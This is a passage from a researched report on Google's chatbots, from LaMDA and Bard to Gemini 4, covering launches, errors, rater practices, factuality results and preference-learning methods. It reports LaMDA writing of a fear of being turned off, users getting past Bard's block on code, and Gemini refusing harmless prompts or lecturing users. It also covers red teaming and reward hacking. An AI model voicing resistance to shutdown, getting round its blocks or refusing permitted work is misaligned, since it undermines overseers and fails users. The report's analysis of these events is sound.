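Pichai first showed LaMDA at Google's developer conference in May 2021, and the company then tested it internally for a year. At the next conference, *Understanding the world through language* (Ghahramani, 2022) announced an improved version, LaMDA 2, and an app in which small groups could try it. Thousands of employees had already tried it, and Quartz reported that Google would next invite selected academics, researchers and policymakers. By 25 August, according to SiliconANGLE (2022), anyone in the US could apply, though Google admitted people gradually. People in New Zealand could apply from October.

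The app offered three things to do:

- In "Imagine It", the user names a place, and LaMDA describes it and suggests questions to ask next.
- In "List It", the user gives a goal, such as planting a vegetable garden, and LaMDA breaks it into smaller tasks.
- In "Talk About It (Dogs Edition)", LaMDA chats about dogs and tries to return to them if the user changes the subject.

These formats made LaMDA's mistakes less harmful. BigDATAwire's *Google Debuts LaMDA 2 Conversational AI System and AI Test Kitchen* (2022) describes an example Pichai prepared for the conference, in which the user imagines being at the deepest part of the ocean. LaMDA put the user in a submarine in the Mariana Trench, with waves crashing against its walls. Waves don't crash at that depth, but the error hardly matters in a game of make-believe. Similarly, a poor suggestion in a list of gardening jobs is easy to ignore,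 and a chatbot that talks only about dogs is unlikely to give advice on subjects like law, where mistakes can do more harm.

For the New Zealand release, Google (2022) described LaMDA's remaining problems. The company had asked product experts to attack the system on purpose (red teaming), and they had found harmful outputs that earlier tests had missed. Some replies stereotyped people by gender or cultural background. LaMDA also sometimes gave no reply to a harmless message because the message contained a term that often appears in hostile ones. Google added filters for forbidden words and phrases, along with techniques to keep conversations on topic. It wrote that these measures had "minimised the risk, but not eliminated it".

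Users could rate each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue, and Google planned to use the ratings to improve later products. But Google's control over the permitted prompts limited what it could learn from users. People who could only discuss dogs, for example, couldn't reveal much about how the chatbot handled questions on medicine or politics. The AI researcher Deborah Raji, quoted in Quartz, objected that this control gave outsiders a "skewed understanding of how the system works".

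### Blake Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient

Before Google let anyone outside the company use LaMDA, one of its testers concluded that it was a person. Blake Lemoine, a software engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, began talking to LaMDA in autumn 2021 to check whether it used discriminatory language. When the conversations turned to religion, LaMDA started to write about its rights and personhood. In April 2022 Lemoine sent senior executives a document titled "Is LaMDA Sentient?" In one exchange, LaMDA wrote that it had a deep fear of being turned off, which "would be exactly like death for me."

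Two managers, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Jen Gennai, looked into the claim and rejected it. Lemoine then invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of a committee of the US Congress. On 6 June Google put him on paid leave for breaching confidentiality, and on 11 June the Washington Post published his story in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022). Google dismissed him on 22 July for violating its employment and data security policies (Cyprus Mail, 2022; CNN, 2022).

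Google's spokesman, Brian Gabriel, told Tiku that a review by ethicists and technologists had found no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and "lots of evidence against it". In the statement printed in Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*, the company called Lemoine's claim "wholly unfounded" and said LaMDA had gone through 11 separate reviews. Google also said that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and nobody else had reached Lemoine's conclusion, according to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient' thinks a chatbot* (2022).

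The number of unconvinced colleagues is weak evidence. Agüera y Arcas himself had just written in the Economist that he increasingly felt he was talking to something intelligent. Gabriel's better argument was that such systems imitate the exchanges found in millions of sentences and can improvise on any fantastical topic. LaMDA could play Mount Everest after a single opening message, so it could presumably also play a machine that fears death, a familiar character in fiction. Google had also trained LaMDA to be interesting, which probably favored a confession of fear over a reminder that LaMDA was a program.

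Lemoine's questions also encouraged this role. Early in the transcript he published, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), he tells LaMDA he assumes it would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient. He and a collaborator joined several sessions into one text and edited some of their own prompts, but not LaMDA's replies, so readers can't always see the exact words that produced an answer.

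Tiku asked LaMDA more neutrally whether it ever thought of itself as a person, and it answered that it thought of itself as "an AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine objected that she had never treated it like a person, so it had told her what she wanted to hear. If he was right, the same objection applies to his own conversations with LaMDA. Answers that follow the questioner's expectations can't show whether the system has an inner life, whether they claim one or deny it.

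The episode confirmed a risk that Google's researchers had described in the LaMDA paper, that people might share personal thoughts with a chatbot that imitates a human, even if they know it isn't one. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's Ethical AI team, told Tiku that she worried about how the illusion of a human speaker would affect people as it improved. Sparrow's rules, which DeepMind published two months after Lemoine's dismissal, forbid the agent to claim feelings or religious beliefs. Such rules would have prevented most of the transcript, but they can't settle whether the system is sentient.

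### The telescope error

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it quickly became popular. Google responded on 6 February 2023, when Pichai announced Bard in *An important next step on our AI journey* (2023) and opened it to "trusted testers". He promised that Google would combine their feedback with its own tests to make sure Bard's answers were safe, high-quality and grounded in real-world information. He said Bard could, for example, explain the discoveries of the James Webb Space Telescope to a nine-year-old.

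Google used the same example in a short advertisement on Twitter. One of Bard's answers was that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope took the first ones in 2004. Coulter and Bensinger reported the error for Reuters on 8 February in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, shortly before Google presented more of Bard's features at an event in Paris.

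The mistake may have come from changing a single word. In September 2022 NASA had announced the Webb telescope's first image of a planet outside the solar system. If a chatbot changes "its first image" to "the first image", the statement becomes false but sounds just as good. LaMDA's search tools and Google's review of its own advertisement were both meant to catch unsupported claims of this kind, and an employee could have caught this one with a single search. A Google spokesperson said the error showed the importance of a rigorous testing process, which the company was starting that week. Most of that testing therefore took place after Google had published the answer.

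Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% that day, and the company lost about $100 billion in market value. Fortune (2023) put its value at $1.27 trillion, down from $1.35 trillion the week before. Investors had reasons to sell besides Bard's wrong answer. At the Paris event, Google gave no details about when it would add Bard to its search engine, and a day earlier Microsoft had shown a version of its Bing search engine that already used OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's demonstration also contained errors, including wrong figures from a clothing company's accounts, yet its shares rose by about 3% on the day Alphabet's fell. Investors seem to have worried at least as much about Google's position in the market as about Bard's accuracy.

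### Opening Bard on a small model

On 21 March 2023 Google opened a waiting list for Bard in the US and the UK. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Hsiao and Collins (2023) called Bard an early experiment and this time pointed out an error themselves. When a user asked for easy indoor plants, Bard gave the ZZ plant the scientific name *Zamioculcas zamioculcas* instead of *Zamioculcas zamiifolia*.

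| | AI Test Kitchen, August 2022 | Bard, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | Small groups in the US, on application | People on a waiting list in the US and the UK |
| Model | LaMDA 2 | A "lightweight" version of LaMDA |
| Subjects | Three fixed demos | Almost anything |
| Main precautions | Word filters and limits on the topic | A warning about errors, a cap on the length of conversations and a link to Search |

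Bard had to serve more users and cover more subjects than AI Test Kitchen, but with a smaller model. Google explained that a much smaller model needs less computing power, so the company could serve more people and collect more feedback. The smaller model was probably less factually accurate, since LaMDA's groundedness had depended heavily on size. How much less is hard to estimate, because Google didn't publish Bard's size and Bard used a newer version of LaMDA. Still, Google seems to have sacrificed some accuracy, even though inaccuracy had embarrassed it in February. Pichai conceded on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* that Bard was like a souped-up Honda Civic in a race against more powerful cars.

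Google left much of the checking to users. Bard often showed several drafts of an answer, and the user could choose between them or ask for a new one. Each answer also had a "Google it" button below it, which suggested search queries and opened Google Search in a new tab. LaMDA's search loop checks a draft before the user sees it. The button helped only people who already suspected a mistake, so a user who had never heard of the ZZ plant would have had little reason to press it.

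In September 2023 Google changed the button to compare Bard's statements with search results. It highlighted a statement in green if Search found similar content and in orange if Search found conflicting content or nothing relevant. This was more convenient than a separate search, but similar content doesn't necessarily support a statement. For example, a page about the Webb telescope's first picture of a distant planet looks very similar to the claim in Google's advertisement, and a reader would still have to open the page to notice the difference.

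### How people tuned Bard

Google published much less about Bard's training than about LaMDA's. SecurityInfoWatch's *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT* reported Google's disclosure that it had fine-tuned Bard with RLHF. This was a change from the original LaMDA, but the rest of the procedure that Google (2023) described in a public explainer resembles LaMDA's, including the reranking of several drafts. When people flag a bad response, trained evaluators can write a better one, which Google then uses for further fine-tuning.

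Google's own staff wrote some of the first of these corrections. CNBC reported in February 2023 that Pichai had asked employees to spend two to four hours testing Bard. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google Search, then asked them to rewrite its bad answers on subjects they knew well, because Bard "learns best by example". This is supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people who know the subject. An astronomer would have immediately corrected the telescope answer, which an ordinary rater might have found convincing.

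The instructions for staff also called for answers that were polite, casual and neutral in tone and made no assumptions about people based on race, religion or similar traits. Employees were not to describe Bard as a person or suggest that it had emotions. If Bard gave legal, medical or financial advice, they were to mark the answer as bad and leave it to the Bard team instead of rewriting it. Several of these instructions match the published rules for Sparrow, but the Bard instructions became public only through the press.

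Google's contractors had less time and often less knowledge of the subject. In July 2023 Bloomberg reported on people who rated Bard's answers through the outsourcing companies Appen and Accenture, some for as little as $14 an hour. They judged whether answers were helpful, relevant and free of errors, sometimes with a deadline of only three minutes. One task involved the dosage of a medicine for high blood pressure. The guidelines didn't require a rigorous fact check, and raters could rely on what they already knew or on a quick web search.

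DeepMind had designed GopherCite's quotations to spare raters this situation. Google replied that raters also judged qualities such as tone, that their ratings didn't directly change Bard's output, and that it had other ways of promoting accuracy. Any single rating may indeed have had no direct effect on the output, especially if Google used it only to measure quality. But ratings used in RLHF do influence a model's later answers, and Google didn't publish how many of the contractors' ratings it used for RLHF.

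### New models and a new name

Google replaced Bard's model twice within the chatbot's first nine months. On 10 May 2023 it moved Bard to PaLM 2, dropped the waiting list and opened the chatbot in more than 180 countries and territories. According to the PaLM 2 technical report, which Willison quotes in *Items tagged bard*, the largest PaLM 2 model has far fewer parameters than the largest PaLM but took more computation to train. This suited a public product because the extra training is a one-time expense, while a smaller network lowers the cost of every answer, which can save a great deal when a chatbot has millions of users. PaLM 2 was also better than PaLM at reasoning and translation in Google's tests.

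Shortly before this, Google lifted a block on Bard writing computer code. Willison notes that Bard could already write code for users who found a way around the block. The block had restricted Bard's behavior without removing the ability, much as a rule against medical advice doesn't erase a network's medical knowledge.

On 6 December 2023 Google moved Bard to Gemini Pro, the middle-sized model of the first Gemini generation. *Google Bard*, a timeline of Google's chatbots, notes that Bard's version had web access and different fine-tuning from the standard model. On 8 February 2024 Google renamed the chatbot Gemini, after the models, having called it Bard for a year and two days. It also began to sell access to Gemini Ultra, the largest model, through a subscription.

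### Too slow, then too hasty

The case that Google moved too slowly rests on how long it had LaMDA before most people could use it. Google had a capable chatbot in 2021, and its researchers published the design in January 2022. The first outsiders to try it, that August, could talk freely only about dogs. Pichai had said that progress depended on people using the technology and giving feedback. OpenAI began collecting feedback from ChatGPT's users in November 2022, and Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into Bing in early February 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that in April, Pichai confirmed Google would add a chatbot to its search engine but still declined to give a date.

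Google had good reasons to be cautious, though. LaMDA often made claims that no source supported, and red teamers were still finding harmful replies in 2022. Bing's chatbot soon showed the risk of a faster release when it insulted some users and declared its love to a reporter. Within two weeks of the launch, Microsoft had limited conversations to five turns.

Some of the evidence that Google then moved too hastily comes from its own employees. In April 2023 Bloomberg reported that staff who tested Bard before its release had called it a liar and warned about dangerous answers. One wrote that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another that its scuba diving advice could cause serious injury or death. In February nearly 7,000 people had viewed an internal message asking Google not to launch Bard. Bloomberg also reported that members of Jen Gennai's team had concluded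 in a risk assessment that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm, and that Gennai, who had earlier reviewed Lemoine's claims, then overruled the assessment.

Gennai replied that the decision had not been hers alone. She said she had added further risks to the reviewers' list and passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited, experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. She didn't dispute that the reviewers had advised against the launch. Their warnings don't show how often Bard gave dangerous answers, since testers tend to report the worst ones. A measured error rate could have shown this, but Google didn't publish one.

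The criticism that Google rushed the launch is convincing on accuracy, particularly since Google had chosen a small model and its own advertisement had failed six weeks earlier. The waiting list limited the number of early users, but a disclaimer doesn't help a diver who believes a wrong answer, and a cap on long conversations doesn't prevent an error in the first reply.

The delay in 2022 helped cause that haste. Gil Luria, a financial analyst quoted by Coulter and Bensinger, said that Google seemed to have "fallen asleep" on adding the technology to its search engine and had then rushed to catch up. In 2022, Google could have let a few thousand outsiders talk to the full-sized LaMDA about any subject, on the same access terms as AI Test Kitchen. Few people would have seen bad answers, and Google would have heard about problems with medicine, diving and astronomy before it had a competitor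 to catch up with.

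## Post-training of Gemini 1.0

Google published little about Bard's training, but it described the next generation in more detail. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on Gemini 1.0, covers the models behind Bard, which Google renamed Gemini, and the versions for developers. Post-training for both combines methods that Google and DeepMind had used separately: example responses, as in FLAN; human comparisons of responses, as in Sparrow; and checks on whether a source supports an answer, as in GopherCite. Google didn't state how many examples or ratings it used.

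### From prompts to a reward

The pipeline has four stages:

1. Google collects prompts that resemble real use, both single questions and longer conversations. Some come from vendors, some from licensed datasets and some from language models.
2. Each prompt gets a target response for supervised fine-tuning. A human expert may write this response, or a model may write it and a person may then revise it.
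3. Raters compare candidate responses to a prompt or judge a single response, on qualities that include creativity, safety and factuality. A reward model learns from these ratings.
4. RLHF trains Gemini with this reward model.

Raters are useful because many tasks are easier to judge than to do. Someone who couldn't write a good sonnet may still be able to pick the better of two. The Gemini team found that the value of the ratings depended greatly on which prompts it chose and how it sampled the candidate responses. If two sonnets are almost identical, for example, a rater's choice between them adds very little to the reward model's training.

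The last two stages repeat, as they did for Sparrow, so that new ratings can correct the reward model's mistakes. For example, if the reward model gives high scores to travel plans that are too long, raters can prefer shorter ones in the next round.

Google measured what RLHF adds to SFT by comparing two Gemini Pro models on questions about images, one trained with SFT alone and the other with SFT and RLHF. Raters saw both models' responses to the same prompt without knowing which model wrote which. Google converted each rating to a number between −1.5 and 1.5, positive if the rater preferred the RLHF model, and called the average the side-by-side (SxS) score. The score was +0.223 (±0.06). If every rating had been either +1 or −1, that would mean the RLHF model won about 61 of 100 comparisons.

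### The consumer and developer variants

Google post-trained each pretrained model in two ways, producing Gemini Apps models for its chatbot and Gemini API models for developers to build into their own products. The chatbot gave free users Gemini Pro and Gemini Advanced subscribers the larger Ultra.

| | Gemini Apps models | Gemini API models |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | Conversation | Conversation and other tasks, such as processing documents |
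| Tools | Google services such as Maps, Flights and Gmail | Search and programming, in Google's experiments |
| Data for other languages | English examples adapted to the local culture | Examples written in the language, and translated English ones |
| Training on images | SFT, then RLHF | SFT |
| Main published tests | Following instructions, comparisons with Bard | Factuality |

Adapting an example means changing its details as well as translating it. For instance, a question about the president of the United States might become one about the prime minister of Japan. For the API models, Google removed examples that would make no sense in another language, such as a request for a poem in iambic pentameter, then translated many examples automatically. At least three people rated each translation, and Google kept it if most of them found it accurate.

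The chatbot also includes software around the model that filters and ranks responses. In Google's tests on subjects such as travel planning, raters preferred the version with tools 78% of the time, excluding ties.

Google tested different qualities on different variants, so the results don't all describe the same system. For example, the factuality scores come from API Pro and don't directly measure the chatbot that most people used.

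### Three factuality targets

*Gemini* separates three situations in which a model can make something up:

- **Answering without a source.** The prompt asks for facts and supplies none, as in "Who is the prime minister of India?" A speech in favour of renewable energy also belongs here, since it needs accurate facts even though the task is partly creative.
- **Attribution to a given source.** The prompt contains the facts, and the response should stay faithful to them. A user might paste in part of a meeting transcript and ask for an email based on it.
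- **Hedging on unanswerable questions.** The model should admit that it can't answer. The question may rest on a false premise, like the one LaMDA received about Yuri Gagarin's Moon landing, or ask about something that the supplied document doesn't mention.

For the first target, annotators fact-checked every response, which GopherCite's raters had not been allowed to do. For the second, they checked each response against the source in the prompt, and a program scored the third. Google compared the finished API Pro with a version that had no training aimed at factuality. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

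| Measure | Without factuality training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate responses, no source given | 6.7% (5.8–7.8) | 3.8% (3.1–4.8) |
| Responses attributable to the given source | 40.2% (37.9–42.5) | 60.0% (57.6–62.1) |
| Accurate hedging on unanswerable prompts | 0% | 69.3% |

The training clearly helped with all three. Google says it halved the rate of inaccuracy, which slightly overstates the 43% fall, from 6.7% to 3.8%. Attribution remained the weakest result in practical terms, because 40% of the responses still fell short even though the model had the source in its prompt.

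The hedging result shows that general post-training contributes little to this behaviour. A model trained to be helpful, but not taught when to admit ignorance, never hedged correctly on this test, and the finished model still failed about 30% of the time.

None of the three measures counts the answerable questions that the model declined, so a program as evasive as the Meena team's GenericBot could score very well on factual errors and hedging. DeepMind had published the share of questions GopherCite answered alongside the quality of its answers, so readers could see the trade-off between the two. Google's figures for Gemini don't show whether the improvement in hedging came with fewer good answers for users.

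### Following instructions

A prompt often contains several instructions. Someone might ask for an invitation that is under 100 words, mentions the date twice, avoids exclamation marks and ends with a question. A program can check whether a response meets a word limit, so for instructions like this Google generated synthetic examples and edited the responses so that they complied.

To test the models, raters received a response and a list of the instructions in its prompt, which numbered from one to dozens. They marked whether the response had followed each instruction.

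| Model | Single instructions followed | Prompts with every instruction followed |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, post-trained | 59.5% | 25.5% |
| Gemini with Pro | 77.8% | 38.5% |
| Gemini Advanced with Ultra | 87.4% | 54.1% |

The difference between the two columns comes mostly from multiplying probabilities. If a model follows each instruction with a probability of 87.4%, independently of the others, it follows all four instructions in the invitation example 58% of the time and all instructions in a set of five 51% of the time. The Gemini team reports that the missed instructions were spread widely across responses, which fits this explanation. If a few impossible prompts had caused the failures, the missed instructions would have been concentrated in a small number of responses.

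The second column usually matters more to a user, because an invitation that meets three of four requirements still needs editing. Ultra's responses to almost half of these prompts would need some editing. However, Google designed the prompts to be difficult, and everyday requests probably contain fewer instructions.

### Comparisons with Bard

Google also compared Gemini with its earlier chatbot, the September 2023 version of Bard, which used PaLM 2. On a set of coding prompts, Gemini with Pro scored +0.19 against Bard, and Gemini Advanced with Ultra scored +0.13 against Gemini with Pro. In Japanese, Portuguese, German, Spanish and Italian, Gemini with Pro beat Bard by between 0.10 and 0.17.

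These gains are modest. When ratings are only +1 or −1, a score of 0.10 means 55 wins in 100, and a score of 0.19 means about 60. The gains also reflect two changes, because Google replaced the pretrained model and revised the post-training at the same time. The image experiment changed only whether the model had RLHF, so it is better evidence for the value of post-training than any of the comparisons with Bard.

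### Safety examples and "constitutions"

Most prompts are harmless, so a model learns little about dangerous ones from a general sample. Google therefore listed about 20 types of harm, including hate speech, and collected prompts likely to provoke each type. It found some of these prompts through automated red teaming, in which a program searches for prompts that make the model fail.

Google also needed good responses to the prompts for the model to imitate. People wrote some of them. For others, Google gave a language model passages from its content policies as "constitutions" and had it revise draft responses to comply with them. If a draft told a user to stop taking a prescribed drug, for example, the model might change it to advise asking a doctor first. The approach borrows from Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022.

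DeepMind had relied on people to judge whether Sparrow broke its written rules. With constitutions, a model applies the policy while producing the training examples, which is much cheaper than paying people to judge every response. But if the model misapplies a vague policy, it can repeat the error in thousands of examples. Google also collected human preferences between responses to harmful prompts and added them to the reward model's training data, so people still had some influence on what counted as safe.

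Safety training on text alone did not work for prompts that combined text with images. The question "How do I make this?" is harmless by itself but not next to a photograph of a bomb, and a model that has learned to recognise dangerous wording would miss the danger. Google created a separate set of safety examples with images. For testing, experienced content moderators found pictures and wrote provocative questions about them, which early models sometimes answered with captions that violated the policies. Google reports notable improvements in later versions of Pro and Ultra.

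The team expected a similar problem across countries, so it asked local experts to choose topics for the training examples. Hate speech in Japan, for instance, targets different groups than it does in the United States.

For its text tests, Google wrote adversarial prompts in 12 languages and withheld some from the developers. It says that policy violations became less frequent from one version to the next, but doesn't give the rates, and it names medical advice and harassment as areas with particular room for improvement. Medical advice was also one of the five areas where training had no apparent effect on Sparrow's rule-breaking. Google's rule on medical advice is now less strict than DeepMind's was for Sparrow. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the policies for that model, which was announced in September 2026, allow medical advice unless it contradicts scientific or medical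 consensus.

Gemini's average bias score was close to zero on BBQ, the multiple-choice test on which reinforcement learning had made Sparrow more biased. The Gemini team doesn't treat this as proof that the problem is solved, because such tests cover only common stereotypes and two genders. Its models' accuracy was also near 99% on most of them, so the tests were no longer very informative.

*Gemini* illustrates the change since Bard with a user's request for a credible-looking web page that states that the Earth is flat. The PaLM 2 version of Bard wrote the page and described its map of the flat Earth as clear and visually appealing. Gemini called the request "ethically questionable", recommended scientific sources such as NASA and suggested prominent disclaimers if the page was satire.

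Google labels the second response "safer and more helpful". It is safer, but whether it is more helpful depends on the user. A comedy writer who wanted a parody page would have received a lecture instead. Google seems to have recognised this weakness later. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the 2.0 and 2.5 models, counts it as progress that the 2.5 models give safe responses without "lecturing end users".

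### The pause in generating images of people

In early February 2024 Google added an image generator to the Gemini app. Three weeks later it stopped the feature from producing images of people. Users who asked for historical figures had received images of people of implausible races and genders. DailyAI's *Google pulls Gemini's image generator feature after controversial results* (2024) gives the US Founding Fathers and Nazi-era German soldiers as examples. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke".

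Google explained the failure the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). The company said it had tuned the feature to avoid known faults of image generators. One aim was to show a range of people. Gemini's users live all over the world, so someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get that, and a picture from a historical setting should fit the setting.

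According to Raghavan, the tuning didn't account for prompts that clearly should not produce a range of people. He said the model also became much more cautious than Google had intended, and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

The first fault was an overcorrection. Variety is a reasonable default when the prompt leaves a person's appearance open, but Google's tuning extended it to prompts that already determined how the person should look. A developer who tested only vague prompts, like the one about football players, would have seen only improvement. The second fault resembles one in AI Test Kitchen, where LaMDA had sometimes ignored a harmless message because it contained a term common in hostile ones. Both systems responded to a surface feature of the prompt rather than to what the user wanted.

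Raghavan didn't explain what the tuning involved. It may have changed the image model's parameters, or the program may have added words to users' prompts before passing them to the model. The fix would depend on the cause, since a developer can delete added words in minutes, while retraining takes longer.

The episode is weak evidence about how Google post-trained the Gemini models. The models can produce images, but the app's feature ran on Imagen 2, a separate image model, and Raghavan stressed that the app was a different product from the underlying models. We can infer more about Google's testing, because ordinary users found the fault within three weeks using obvious historical prompts. Google had probably tried few of these before the launch. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned.

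### Search inside the model

A model can hedge to avoid giving a wrong answer, but a search may find the right one. In Google's experiments with an early Gemini 1.0 API Pro model, fine-tuning the model to use tools raised its accuracy on RealTime QA, a set of questions about recent news, from 39.2% to 70.8%. Accuracy on NaturalQuestions, where most answers change less often, rose only nine points, from 59.0% to 68.0%.

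Gemini 2.0 was the first family that Google trained to call tools such as Google Search natively, according to the paper *Gemini 2.5*. The model writes its own query and answers from the results, citing sources. Gemini 2.5 alternates between searching and reasoning. For example, to work out how old the architect of the Sydney Opera House was when it opened, it could search for the architect's name, then for his date of birth and the opening date, and then subtract. It can also search again to check a draft answer. LaMDA had used a similar loop.

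Google reported leading scores for these models on several factuality tests. Two of the tests correspond to targets from Gemini 1.0. SimpleQA tests answers given without a source, and FACTS Grounding, which Google released in December 2024, tests faithfulness to a document the user supplies. Neither test clearly scores a wrong answer lower than "I don't know".

### Independent measurements up to Gemini 4

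In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, proposed a test in which a correct answer raises a model's net score, a wrong one lowers it by the same amount, and declining to answer has no effect. The scale runs from −100 to 100. Their hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. It therefore measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't know the answer, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of all answers are wrong.

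Gemini 3 Pro illustrates the difference. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that the model had the highest accuracy of the 40 tested, 53%, but a hallucination rate of 88%, no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. When it didn't have the correct answer, it rarely said so. Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

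At its launch in September 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 15%, which Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* described as the lowest among leading models. Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon* also reports that Argon answered 51% of questions correctly, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 63% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 51%. Engadget gives 54% for Astra, but this is the same as its figure for another OpenAI model and is probably a slip. One can estimate from these percentages what happened to every 100 questions.

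| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53 | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 51 | 7 | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 19 | 18 |

Argon answered about as many questions correctly as Gemini 3 Pro had ten months earlier. Nearly all of its improvement came from declining questions that the older model would have got wrong. Google had trained this ability into Gemini 1.0 as hedging, but this test also shows that it has a drawback.

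Argon gave 12 fewer correct answers and 12 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than Astra. Subtracting wrong answers from correct ones gives about 44 for both, so which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, as does the choice of GopherCite's threshold.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so newer scores are not comparable with the ones above. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google released shortly after Argon, is second with 11%. Carbon has the highest net score, 54, although the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls it the least likely to hallucinate. When it lacks the answer, Carbon guesses wrongly more often than Argon, but it makes up for this by answering more questions correctly.

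These tests measure what a model can recall, so they don't cover errors like the unsupported claims in Google's AI Overviews.

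## Google's research on learning from preferences

Gemini 1.0 learned from human preferences through a reward model and RLHF, as Sparrow had. This method is expensive, hard to tune and vulnerable to errors in the reward model. In 2023 and 2024, researchers at Google and Google DeepMind published seven methods that address one or more of these problems. Google's 2025 report on Gemma 3, one of its open models, names three of them: WARM, WARP and BOND. The other four, SLiC-HF, RSO, IPO and ReST, appear mainly in research papers.

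### What makes RLHF expensive

The usual algorithm for RLHF is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). According to *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), a typical PPO setup keeps four networks in memory: the model in training, an unchanged copy of it for the KL penalty, the reward model, and a value model that estimates from an unfinished response how good the whole will be. If all four are the same size, the developer can train a model only a quarter as large as the memory would otherwise allow.

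PPO is also slow because the model has to generate new responses throughout training, and each batch can't start until the update from the previous one is finished. Tuning it takes specialist knowledge.

Another problem is that the reward model makes errors. The best one that Zhao and colleagues trained agreed with human raters on 73% of comparisons it had not seen before. Researchers call exploiting these errors reward hacking.

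### SLiC-HF and the margin between two responses

SLiC-HF stands for sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback. It replaces reinforcement learning with a loss, a number that training makes as small as possible. For a prompt with one preferred and one rejected response, the loss is

max(0, δ − log P(preferred) + log P(rejected)) − λ log P(reference)

P is the probability the model gives to the whole response. The first term falls to zero once the log-probability of the preferred response exceeds that of the rejected one by the margin δ, which the team set to 1. The second term, weighted by λ, is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on a reference response. It keeps the model near its starting point without a second copy of the model in memory.

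Suppose the model assigns a log-probability of −21.0 to the preferred summary of a text and −20.5 to the rejected one. The first term is then 1 + 21.0 − 20.5 = 1.5. If the reference summary has a log-probability of −25 and λ is 0.1, the second term adds 2.5, for a total of 4.0. After some training, the two summaries might have log-probabilities of −20.2 and −21.4. The gap of 1.2 is larger than the margin of 1, so the first term is zero and this pair no longer pushes the two probabilities apart.

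The pairs can come from existing human comparisons of other models' responses. They can also come from the model being trained, which writes eight responses to each prompt. A ranking model, trained on human comparisons to pick the better of two responses, then runs a knockout tournament among the eight, which yields seven pairs. The two models can generate and rank all the responses before training starts, so training needs only one network in memory.

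Zhao and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using a T5 model with 770 million parameters. The win rate below is how often the 11-billion-parameter ranking model ranked a summary above the one the post's author wrote.

| Training | Win rate | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 45.0% | 24 |
| More SFT, on the best of eight samples | 65.4% | 28 |
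| SLiC-HF on existing comparisons | 82.9% | 41 |
| SLiC-HF on the model's own samples | 86.2% | 38 |

The ranking model had also chosen the training pairs for the last row, so it probably overrates that version. But human raters agreed with the general result. Given four summaries of each of 100 posts, they chose the SLiC-HF summary 73% of the time and the original author's 13%.

Raters also preferred SLiC-HF to an OpenAI model that was about eight times larger and trained with PPO, by 66% to 34%. But the SLiC-HF summaries were longer, at 37 words against 33, and at similar lengths the two systems did about equally well. The experiment therefore supports SLiC-HF mainly as a way to reach similar quality with less computation. When SLiC-HF was trained on existing comparisons, its summaries kept getting longer without stabilizing.

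### RSO and where the pairs come from

Researchers at Stanford published a rival method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), in the same month as SLiC-HF. It starts from the earlier formula for the best probabilities under a KL penalty, which contains the factor e^(reward/β). Solving this for the reward gives β × log(tuned probability / starting probability), plus a constant. DPO puts this expression into the usual formula for a rater's choice between two responses and fits the dialogue model directly to the comparisons, so it needs no separate reward model.

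Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, point out a weakness in this approach. To estimate the best possible model accurately, one should compare responses drawn from that model, but DPO usually learns from responses by other models. Their method, rejection-sampling optimisation (RSO), approximates the missing responses:

1. A ranking model learns from the existing human comparisons.
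2. The fine-tuned model writes 64 candidate responses to a prompt.
3. The program accepts each candidate with probability e^((r − r_max)/β), where r is its reward and r_max is the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted. It stops when it has eight.
4. The ranking model labels pairs of accepted responses, and the dialogue model trains on them.

The team set β to 0.5. At that value, the top candidate always passes, a candidate half a point behind passes 37% of the time, and one two points behind passes 2% of the time. As β approaches zero, the program keeps only the highest-scoring candidates, while a very large β lets everything through. A developer who doubts the reward model can therefore choose a larger β, just as they could choose a larger KL penalty.

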